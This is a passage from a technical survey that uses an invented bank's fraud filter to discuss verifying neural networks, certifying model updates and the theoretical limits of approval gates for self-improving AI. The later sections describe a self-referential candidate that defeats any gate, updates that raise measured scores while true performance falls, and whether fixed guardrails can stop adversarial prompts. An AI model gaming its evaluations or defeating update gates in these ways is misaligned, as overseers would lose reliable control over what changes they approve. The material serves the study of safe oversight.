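This policy preserves only guarantees that don't depend on the model's age. A separate check against the current list of stolen cards works just as well with an old model, but the model's approved error rate may no longer hold after four days of drift.

### A hard limit on the age of information

The age of information is the time since the newest data available to a system were collected. Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, combine a hard limit on this age with a regret bound. In their setting, several sensors share a radio link to a controller, which divides the airtime among them in each time slot. If a sensor's data have age A and its refresh level is r, between 0 and 1, the age in the next slot is

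1 + (1 − r)A.

A sensor's age grows by 1 without a refresh and becomes 1 after a complete one. To keep the age at or below a limit D, the controller must set the refresh level r to at least (A + 1 − D)/A, where A is the current age. With a limit of 6, a sensor at age 6 needs a refresh level of at least 1/6, while one at age 5 needs no refresh yet.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Observe the ages and the current quality of the link, and work out which divisions of airtime keep every sensor within its limit.
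2. Move the proposed division to the nearest safe one, and carry it out.
3. Observe the loss, such as the total age of all the data, and how it changes with the division.
4. Take a small step from the division carried out in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The result is the next proposal.

Zhang and Mo prove that no age ever exceeds its limit if the ages start within their limits and every slot has at least one safe division. The regret over T slots, compared with any fixed division that would have been safe in every slot, is at most RG√T, where R is at most √2 and G is an upper bound on how steeply the loss can change. Both results hold for any sequence of link conditions, including an adversarial one.

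This safety filter preserves the cost guarantee of the learner inside it, which safety filters normally invalidate. The safe divisions form a convex set, and moving a point to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any member of that set, so the correction never moves the learner away from the safe division it is competing with. A weakness of the comparison is that it applies the fixed division to the ages the algorithm produced, not to those that would have resulted from using that division all along. Arora and colleagues raised the same objection to ordinary regret against an adaptive adversary.

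The assumption that a safe division always exists is strong, because the algorithm plans only one slot ahead. Suppose four sensors have limits of 6, 7, 8 and 9, each transmission refreshes only its own sensor, and every age has reached its limit. The controller then needs at least 55% of the link's full capacity. If interference cuts the capacity to 50% for one slot, some sensor must exceed its limit. If every age had been one lower, all four sensors would have stayed within their limits even through a slot with no link. The train's filter avoids this problem by checking that a safe action will remain available, but the age algorithm doesn't check this. *On the Robustness of Age for Learning-Based Wireless Scheduling in Unknown Environments* (2026) studies a scheduler that stays stable when its constraints are temporarily impossible to meet, but those constraints concern average throughput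 over a time window.

The guarantee also assumes that the controller can divide each slot into arbitrarily small shares. Suppose two sensors each have age 2 and an age limit of 2. Giving each sensor half the airtime keeps both at age 2, but if a slot holds only one indivisible packet, one sensor reaches age 3. When packets can fail at random, the theorem bounds only the expected age.

Zhang and Mo tested the algorithm in ten simulated runs of 1,000 slots, with the same four limits. They designed the link to draw learning algorithms away from the safe choice.

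| Method | Slots with a missed limit | Largest excess age | Total age over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent without the safety step | 41.3% | 4.70 | 20,703 |
| Long-term constraint | 1.65% | 1.26 | 7,950 |
| Most urgent sensor first | 64.0% | 11.8 | 20,563 |
| Sensors in turn | 63.6% | 12.96 | 20,674 |
| Zhang and Mo's algorithm | 0% | 0 | 20,075 |

The method with a long-term constraint kept the data at an average age of about 2 slots, compared with 5 for the algorithm that never missed a limit. Zhang and Mo attribute this difference to enforcing safety. But they didn't add their safety step to the long-term method, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference the hard limit causes.

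In a separate test, small random errors in carrying out the division caused misses in 47% of slots. A safety margin of about 1.5 times the size of the error eliminated the misses. The algorithm also has to find the nearest safe division before each slot begins. If it stops early at a safe division that isn't the nearest, the limits still hold and only the regret grows. Zhang and Mo say that errors of order 1/√T are small enough to keep the regret at order √T, but their formula requires errors of order 1/T.

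The controller in this work knows the link's quality before it acts. *Regret for Age-of-Information Scheduling under Non-Stationary Channels* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that have to discover which channels are good while conditions drift. For a fixed total amount of drift, their regret grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. They minimise the total age without a hard limit on any sensor's age.

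## Certifying updates before they take effect

While the bank checks a new fraud filter, the one in use gets older. The bank can shorten the wait in two ways. It can speed up the proof for each new model, which challenges the third premise of the incompatibility argument. Or it can prove in advance that a range of models is acceptable and keep every update inside that range, which challenges the second premise as well.

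### Proving a property of one network

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can't check every input. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a tiny fraud filter has one input, x, and calculates

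h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x), score = h₂ − h₁.

The filter blocks a payment if the score is at least 0.3. The bank wants proof that it blocks every payment with x between 0.4 and 0.6. For these inputs, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and h₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is below 0.3, so the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.4, with the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 0.6.

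Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is zero and the score is at least 0.4. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, h₂ is at least 0.5 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.3. Both halves pass, which proves the property.

This procedure, branch and bound, is the basis of most complete verifiers, which always find a proof or a counterexample given enough time. For networks with many inputs, they usually split on whether the number entering a neuron is positive or negative. In the worst case, a network with r such neurons needs 2^r pieces, so choosing good splits matters a great deal.

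Plain intervals need no splitting if the network gives tight bounds. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, report that the bounds can be weak for general networks but become tight when training takes them into account. They also need little computation. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), bounding the output over a range of inputs takes two forward passes (a forward pass is the calculation that produces an ordinary answer).

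### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on five of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per query | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
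|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | about 1.5 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

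Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because transformers, the networks behind language models, contain more complicated operations than the other networks, and some of the VGG16 queries let only one pixel change. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could verify, so the unsolved share would be lower among ordinary images.

The properties being proved also differ. The controller certificates must hold for every state the controller may encounter, but those networks have at most six inputs. For the image classifiers, each proof covers only small changes to one picture, so proofs for 200 pictures don't guarantee that the classifier will resist such changes to another picture.

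Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That benchmark contains few known counterexamples, so it may not expose a faulty verifier. The competition penalised ACT for ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a claim that none exists currently means trusting the verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

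Training a network to be verifiable doesn't guarantee a quick proof. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to resist changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 of the full range in each colour value. With the smaller limit, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. With the larger limit, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5%. For some networks, the verifier ran out of time on up to 14% of images, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

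Verification of language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next-token prediction under very small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.002, it certifies about 40% of the samples. The method multiplies its bounds by a safety factor of two, which eliminated every false certificate found in 450 sampled checks. A factor of 1.5 would raise the certified share to 54%. Because the factor was chosen using sampled checks, these certificates are weaker than the competition's proofs.

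### Reusing an earlier proof

If the bank updates its filter every night, it has to prove each property again, even though the new filter behaves much like the old one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a verifier, IVAN, that uses this similarity.

Branch and bound produces a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the proof is complete when the bounds succeed on every leaf. In an example from the paper, the proof for the original network needs a tree of nine nodes, so the verifier calculates nine sets of bounds. If the verifier starts from scratch on an updated network, it needs an identical tree. IVAN starts at the five leaves of the old tree and skips the four calculations that failed last time. It also removes splits that contributed little, which leaves three calculations.

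This shortcut doesn't weaken the proof, because IVAN reuses only the old proof's choice of splits and recalculates the bounds for the new network on every leaf. If the bounds on a leaf don't prove the property, IVAN splits that leaf further. The new network must have the same structure as the old one, since each split refers to a particular neuron.

Ugare and colleagues report an average speedup of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the aircraft networks, with a maximum of 43 times. The competition's 200 CIFAR-100 queries could take up to 5.6 hours in total, which a speedup of 2.4 would cut to 2.3 hours. That would be fast enough for nightly updates, but not for a filter that changes after every label, or every 86 milliseconds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) handles the opposite case, where the network stays the same and the property changes.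 It records combinations of splits the verifier has already ruled out and gives conditions for reusing them safely.

### A region of acceptable models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues complete the proof before anyone proposes an update. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of parameter space that contains the current model and in which every model meets the requirement. Parameter space has one dimension for each parameter, so every point in it is a complete model. The requirement is a limit on an average, such as an error rate of at most δ on the kind of data the model has already learned. A region that contains only the current model qualifies but allows no updates, so they look for a large one.

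Finding the largest region is intractable if the region can have any shape, so the method uses simple shapes, mainly boxes, which give each parameter its own interval. Interval bound propagation works much as before, except that the input is now fixed and the weights vary. In the tiny filter, let a be the weight of 2 in h₁ and b the weight of 1 in h₂. A payment with x = 0.6 has a score of 0.4. If a and b can each move by up to w, the lowest possible score is 0.4 − 1.2w, so every filter in the box blocks this payment if w is at most 0.083.

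Bounding the outputs for a whole box takes at most four forward passes per example, because multiplying a range of weights by a range of neuron outputs takes four ordinary matrix products. With fixed weights, it would take two.

The search for a large box repeats these steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the average error of every model in the box.
2. Increase a penalty λ if the bound exceeds the limit δ, and reduce it, but never below zero, if it doesn't.
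3. Move the ends of the intervals a small step in the direction that most increases the size of the box minus λ times the excess error.
4. If the current model is no longer in the box, extend the box to include it.

This is a primal-dual search, which adjusts both the solution and the penalty for breaking the limit. The search requires a measure that changes smoothly, so it replaces accuracy with the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Because the search can end with a box that slightly breaks the limit, the method then recalculates the bound using true accuracy, and this final calculation is the certificate.

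Any training algorithm can now produce any update. The method then projects the result into the box by moving each parameter that lies outside its interval to the nearest end. Suppose the box allows a to vary from 1.92 to 2.08 and b from 0.92 to 1.08. A fraud ring corrupts some labels, and training produces a = 2.3 and b = 0.97. With these values, the score of the payment with x = 0.6 would fall to 0.20, and the filter would approve it. Projection reduces a to 2.08 and leaves b unchanged, so the score is 0.33 instead.

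This answers both premises. New data can move the model only within the box, even if an opponent chooses the data. The proof takes a lot of computation, but it comes first. Each update then requires only checking that every parameter is within its interval, which is quick enough to repeat after every label. One certificate covers any number of updates, whereas testing each new model separately creates more chances for error, as the next section explains. Fulton and Platzer (2019) had earlier proposed "verification-preserving model updates" for reinforcement learning, where the model describes the system's environment.

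If the system learns a series of tasks, the method calculates a new box after each one and keeps only the part that all the boxes share. If the box for a second task allows a to vary from 2.0 to 2.3, the shared interval runs from 2.0 to 2.08. This overlap can shrink but never grow, so the model has less and less room to learn. An operator that has kept some old data can avoid this by searching for a new box around the current model that meets all the old requirements.

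### What the restriction costs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In each of 100 runs, a small network with two convolutional layers learned the tasks one after another. In the easiest version, the network was given the pair of digits to choose between. In the second, it classified each digit as odd or even. In the hardest, it had to choose among all the digits seen so far.

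They compared the boxes with ordinary training and with two established ways to reduce forgetting that offer no guarantee, elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting. They also tested InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box and shrinks it until it meets an accuracy target. All the methods designed to prevent forgetting did well in the easiest version, but average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated in the other two. The new method was competitive in both, and its certified bounds left the model more freedom than InterContiNet's, which tended to collapse. The paper shows the certified minimum accuracies only as lines on charts.

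In the reported results for the hardest version, a network restricted to a plain box classified only 20% of the second pair of digits correctly after learning them. The box is so restrictive because the search widens the intervals of parameters that hardly matter, which enlarges the box without a penalty, and leaves little room for the important parameters to change. The best boxes therefore appear early in the search, so the method saves several along the way.

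Freezing the parameters that matter most to the old task raised accuracy on the new digits to 39% at best. With some data from the new task, the search could instead find the parameters that this task needed and freeze most of the others. Accuracy then rose to 73%, although it varied widely between the 15 runs. The bank could do the same once it has labels for a new type of fraud. The certificate would still be valid because it depends only on the old data.

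For Split-CIFAR, which uses small photographs, the researchers trained a larger network (ResNet18) on the first task. They then retrained only the classifier at its end, so the boxes covered a small part of the network.

The language experiments restricted learning in the same way. In one, five commercial and open models converted text into lists of numbers, and a single layer learned to recognise hate speech from those numbers. The researchers certified a box for that layer on one dataset and then retrained it on five others. In the other experiment, a classifier that labels English reviews as positive, neutral or negative learned from texts in other languages. In both experiments, the certified minimums on the original task were high enough to be useful, and accuracy on the new data was sometimes as good as a baseline without boxes. But each baseline used one particular language model,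 so some of the good results may come from better language models rather than the method. None of these experiments updated a language model itself.

The method added a moderate amount of training time, taking 43 seconds on average to learn two Split-MNIST tasks, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the search for the box, but the search took only 13 of the 27 additional seconds. The rest probably comes from projecting the model during training.

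### From a sample to a promise

The requirement concerns average performance on all data of a given kind, but the bank can calculate it only for a sample. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. For a measure between 0 and 1, N examples and a failure probability β, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, the margin is about 0.019. If every model in the box has an accuracy of at least 90% on the sample, the certified accuracy is therefore 88.1%. The paper also offers Chebyshev's inequality, which would require a margin of up to 0.158.

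One margin is enough for all the models in the box. For each example, interval propagation calculates the largest error any model in the box could make, which depends only on the box and the example. The inequality applies to the average of these largest errors, and no model in the box can have a higher average error.

For the invented bank, the margin determines whether a useful box exists. Suppose the bank wants to promise that updates never reduce the share of frauds caught below 75%. With 10,000 labelled frauds, which take ten days to collect, the margin is 1.9 points, so the worst model in the box must catch at least 76.9% of the sample. The current filter catches 80%, which leaves some room for change. With only 1,000 frauds, the margin would be 5.9 points, and even the current filter would fall short of the required 80.9%. Genuine payments are easier because the bank has far more of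 them. A sample of a million reduces the margin to 0.19 points, though certifying the box then takes as much computation as scoring four days of payments.

The calculation is valid only if the bank chooses the box without looking at the sample it uses for the certificate. Otherwise the search can favour a box that happens to do well on those examples. In their text, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training. But their published algorithm trains each model and fits its box on the same examples, and they describe no separate set for the certificate. If the experiments followed that algorithm, the certified values are correct for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't extend them to new examples.

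Two other details weaken the statistical guarantee. The Split-MNIST search saves a box every 20 steps for 200 steps, which gives ten boxes to choose from. To cover all ten, the bank would have to divide the failure probability by ten, which raises the margin for 10,000 examples from 0.019 to 0.021. The version that keeps old data recalculates its box from only 200 examples per task, which requires a margin of 0.13 at 99.9% confidence. A bank can avoid all these problems by setting aside enough labelled payments, but it can't then train on them.

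### Depth, individual cases and drift

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper. If the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to 3, an uncertainty of 0.001 in the first layer's outputs can grow to about 59 after ten more layers. Interval propagation treats all the changes as adding up, although many would cancel out in any actual model in the box. The search therefore has to give the early layers very narrow intervals, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers may effectively freeze. The last layer can change more because its uncertainty doesn't pass through any further layers.

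Adapting only the last layer is a limitation when a new task needs new features. A fraud filter restricted in this way can change how it weighs known warning signs but can't learn to detect an unfamiliar one. The method can in principle handle a network of any size, but the box of permitted parameter values may be too small to allow useful learning.

The certificate also doesn't protect individual cases. An update could make the filter miss a fraud it used to catch, as long as the average stays within the limit. To protect specific cases, the bank could list 500 known frauds and require every model in the box to block each one, as in the example with x = 0.6. This needs no sampling margin because the promise covers only those 500 payments.

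The certificate also does not require the model to improve. The definition of a safe update sets no condition on the new task, because an opponent may have chosen its data. So an update can keep the error rate on old tasks within its limit and still make the filter worse at detecting this week's fraud.

Drift can make the promise much less valuable without making it false. Suppose the bank has certified that every filter in the box catches at least 75% of the frauds in its sample. A new kind of fraud then appears, and the filter misses all of it, while the mix of older kinds stays the same. If the new kind makes up 5% of frauds, the guaranteed share caught falls to about 71%, and if it makes up half, to 37.5%.

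## What no approval test for updates can promise

If the bank tests each new fraud filter separately, instead of certifying a whole box of filters at once, it risks a new error every night. Suppose its test has a 5% chance of approving a filter that is no better than the current one. If none of a year's 365 candidates is an improvement, the bank still approves about 18 of them. Each may be slightly worse than the filter it replaces, and the losses add up. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Two policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved useful changes. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms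 in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of error control works only if the data are i.i.d. over the whole period.

An update gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a change before it takes effect. Several recent papers argue that no gate can avoid such problems entirely, but their proofs depend on premises that an operator can sometimes reject.

### Limited risk and unlimited progress

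Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth update if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens sets two requirements, the "dual conditions":

- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, which leaves some chance of never accepting an unsafe update.
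- The sum of all the aₙ is infinite, which rules out a gate that eventually rejects everything.

The gate in the theorem is a classifier that accepts an update if certain features, such as its size or its results on a few tests, fall in a chosen region. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so unsafe updates can fall in any region that safe updates can. It also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe updates stay the same and that the risk falls as a power law, with δₙ at most c/nᵖ for some p above 1.

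The proof compares how common each set of features is among safe and unsafe updates. If no set of features is more than K times as common among safe updates as among unsafe ones, then aₙ is at most Kδₙ in every round. A finite total risk therefore implies a finite total of accepted safe updates.

In general this ratio has no upper limit, but very large values are rare. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives

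aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where β is below 1 and C depends on how much the distributions differ. With power-law risk, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/n^(pβ). If large ratios are rare enough, one can choose β so that pβ is above 1, and the sum is finite.

For example, suppose the features of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart (a separation of 1), and the risk is 1/n². With β = 2/3, C is about 2.72, so aₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These bounds add up to less than 10, so on average the gate would accept fewer than ten safe updates, however long the system ran.

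The theorem doesn't cover every finite risk budget. If the risk falls more slowly than any of these power laws, its total can still be finite, as with 1/(n ln² n), but the proof no longer works. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both requirements. For bell curves, a direct calculation confirms that it does.

### A million updates

A second theorem avoids this gap by fixing the number of updates. Suppose the system proposes a million updates and the total risk may be at most 1. The best classifier divides the risk equally, so it may accept each unsafe update with a probability of at most one in a million. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is then 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe update. At separation 1, this is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe update, and only about 87 in a million safe updates (0.0087%) exceed it.

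This ceiling depends heavily on the separation. The same formula gives about 2,950 at separation 2. In Scrivens's tests on simulated robots, the separation was below 0.1, which would allow fewer than two.

The gate would accept 87 updates on average if every proposal were safe. The total risk of 1 is the average number of unsafe updates it would accept if every proposal were unsafe. If 19% of proposals were safe, as in one of Scrivens's simulations, the gate would accept about 17 safe updates and 0.8 unsafe ones on average.

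If the invented bank proposed one update a night for ten years with a total risk of 1, it could accept at most about 26 safe updates at separation 1. If it could reverse bad updates before they did much harm, it might tolerate a 1% risk on each update. It could then accept at most about 340 safe updates, but it could also accept up to 36 unsafe ones.

### How a verifier escapes

A sound verifier accepts an update only if it can prove that the update is safe, so its risk of accepting an unsafe one is zero. Scrivens's example uses a ball around a model that engineers have already shown to be safe, which is a simpler version of the previous section's boxes of acceptable parameters. Suppose a robot's path under that model stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance of 1 can shift the path by at most L. Any change smaller than m/L then leaves the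 robot clear of the obstacles, so the verifier only has to measure how far the parameters have moved. In one simulation, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073.

The theorem covers any accept-or-reject rule that satisfies its premises, although Scrivens presents this as a divide between classification and verification. The ball test is also an accept-or-reject rule, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the overlap premise is false for the feature it uses. Only safe updates can land inside the ball. A learned classifier that measured the same distance could use the same region. The important difference is whether the gate has information that identifies a region with no unsafe updates, and a proof is a reliable way to find one.

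Scrivens estimates that a verifier would accept 500,000 updates in the same million rounds, compared with 87 for the classifier. The 500,000 figure assumes an acceptance rate of 50%. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens reports roughly that rate for a controller with 240 parameters when random changes to each parameter have a standard deviation of 0.00033. With changes of 0.01, the size used to test classifiers on the same controller, the ball accepts fewer than one update in a million.

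In another run with the smaller changes, the ball test accepted all 500 updates. A typical change of that size has a total length of about 0.005, so two or three in random directions would together reach the edge of the ball. The 500 acceptances are therefore plausible only if each change was made to the starting model rather than to the result of the previous update.

The count also doesn't measure how much each update achieves. When Scrivens used gradients to search for improvements inside a ball, 200 accepted updates raised performance by only 2.95% and used up 95% of the radius. To go further, the system has to verify a new centre and draw a new ball around it. Ten successive balls raised performance by 10.4%, but the controller moved closer to the obstacles, and its safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated robot arm, however, where "safe" meant keeping the reward above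 a threshold, the margin grew as the arm improved.

### Proved and estimated constants

The ball is sound only if L is a true upper bound. For small controllers, Scrivens calculates a proved bound, but it can be very pessimistic. With 17,408 parameters, it gives a radius about 770 times smaller than the one obtained by estimating L from sampled changes. For language models, the proved bounds allow about three and a half training steps on a model the size of GPT-2 and about two on one with 7 billion parameters.

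The main GPT-2 experiment therefore used an estimate of L from 100 random directions, with a safety factor of five. Scrivens trained 147,456 added parameters and counted a changed version of the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the trained model's value. All 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe. That result is compatible with up to about 6% of such changes being unsafe, and random changes are unlikely to include the worst direction among 147,456 dimensions.

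In a smaller experiment, Scrivens added obstacles to the robot arm's workspace, and one of five repetitions produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. A sound verifier cannot make such errors, so at least one estimate must have been wrong.

Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, for 200 steps. The ball approved 158 steps, and the other 42 passed a safety test with ten prompts. In a repeat with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 models it checked and found the final model unsafe. Either training continued from rejected models or the ball was too large. An operator relying on the ten-prompt test would have had no warning of either problem.

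### Collecting more evidence

The classifier theorem also assumes that the gate has only limited information about each update. A gate that can run more tests can reduce the overlap. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to relax the proof requirement of the Gödel machine, an older design that rewrites its own code only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. The paper's gate freezes each candidate, compares it with the current model on fresh cases, and accepts it if a statistical test shows an improvement.

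As in Deng's audits, the tests share a total failure probability δ, and test k can use δ/(k(k+1)). The probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is therefore at most δ.

The number of cases needed grows slowly. To have a 1−β chance of approving a true gain of μ, a simple test with error probability α needs about

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

cases. For a gain of two percentage points and a 90% chance of approval, a single test with a 5% error probability needs about 53,000 cases. If the 5% has to cover the system's whole life, the millionth test needs about 249,000. With enough cases, the gate can keep its total risk finite and go on accepting improvements of this size forever.

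The bank would struggle to collect that much evidence. To prove a two-point rise in the share of frauds caught, it would need 249,000 labelled frauds, which would take 249 days to arrive. More sensitive tests need fewer cases when the two filters agree on most payments, but smaller gains need many more. A gain of 0.2 points needs 100 times as many cases as a two-point gain.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit similar to Scrivens's. If the evidence from one test can never be more than C times as likely under a real improvement as under none, the expected number of acceptances over the system's life is at most Cδ. Because C can be as large as 2^512 for a test with 512 yes-or-no observations, this bound is of little use for predicting when progress would stop in practice.

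The drawbacks of caution appear much sooner. Wu and colleagues simulated a program that adjusts its own settings for numerical integration. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one update that wasn't an improvement. With the lifetime budget, no run did, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. With a plain 5% test for each update, no run made this error either, and the program needed fewer evaluations than with the lifetime budget. In artificial tasks with small improvements, the lifetime budget accepted about 0.3 useful updates per run, compared with 1.3 for the plain test.

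Progress can also stop because the system is already good. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their test approves a change only if the gain on tasks the agent used to fail exceeds the largest permitted loss on tasks it used to pass, plus an allowance for measurement error. With high probability, the guaranteed gains from successive updates then add up.

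Scores cannot exceed 1, so an agent close to that limit has too little left to gain for the gate to approve an update. Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks, the gate permits an average change of 0.05 on the others, and the measurement errors total 0.03. The gate then cannot approve anything once the agent's average score reaches about 0.92, even if a better version exists. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's own losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, lets the agent improve beyond this ceiling.

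### A candidate that depends on the verdict

Scrivens's result concerns limited information. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that a gate can fail even if it can read every candidate's complete code. They treat an agent as a program that may run for any length of time. The agent's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise. The gate must always finish, and it must accept every improvement and nothing else.

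To show that no such gate exists, they start with an agent p that outputs 0, so its score is 0, and construct a candidate q:

1. q contains a copy of the gate and has access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about programs, guarantees that such a program exists.
2. q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
3. If the gate's answer is "accept", q outputs 0. If the answer is "reject", q outputs 1.

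If the gate accepts q, then q is no better than p, and if it rejects q, then q is an improvement, so the gate fails in both cases. The paper comes with a version of the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this result is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is such a property. Their proof also constructs a specific candidate that defeats the gate, and it extends to a task that looks easier, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. The list can contain one program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by copies of p. The gate fails even if it can read the code that generates the list.

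Randomness doesn't help if the gate must be right with probability at least two thirds in every case. A slower program could try all the gate's possible coin flips and take the majority answer, which would make it a gate of the kind already ruled out. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its past decisions.

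An operator can give up one of the two demands. A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. The theorem therefore does not rule out a gate that only has to be safe. It also does not apply to the bank's fraud filter if that is an ordinary neural network, because such a network performs a fixed number of operations and cannot run the gate inside itself. It matters for agents that write and execute code. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person either, but the proof does not show that the person will judge correctly.

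### When measured scores rise and true scores fall

Time limits also remove the contradiction. Suppose a candidate scores only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a limited number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and pick one that beats the current agent, if there is one. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because running the gate takes more than T steps. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

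This guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that the gate accepts although each makes the agent worse. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
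| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The approval test already counted the second answer as a failure because it was slow, so the test records only the gain. This can happen without an attack. Unlike bio-creep, this decline doesn't come from chance errors, so running the same test on a larger sample would not reveal it.

Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would expose the lost answers. The operator should compare the new version with a much older one as well as the previous one, because the loss from one update may be small. It is still an open question how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

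### Fixed guardrails and adaptive attackers

A guardrail is a check that blocks unacceptable requests to an AI system. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite, fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A journal published the result in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, publicised it in June.

The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It runs as follows:

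1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of such a statement. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first x for which it found one.
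4. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only has to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify such a statement for large n. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, which has no bearing on whether x is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length. Vassilev also defines the set that x comes from as the prompts the policy blocks, so the proof concerns prompts that have already failed to get through. The conclusion also has simple counterexamples. A guardrail that blocks everything is finite and fixed, and no prompt evades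 it. A system that answers only 100 approved questions is nearly as secure.

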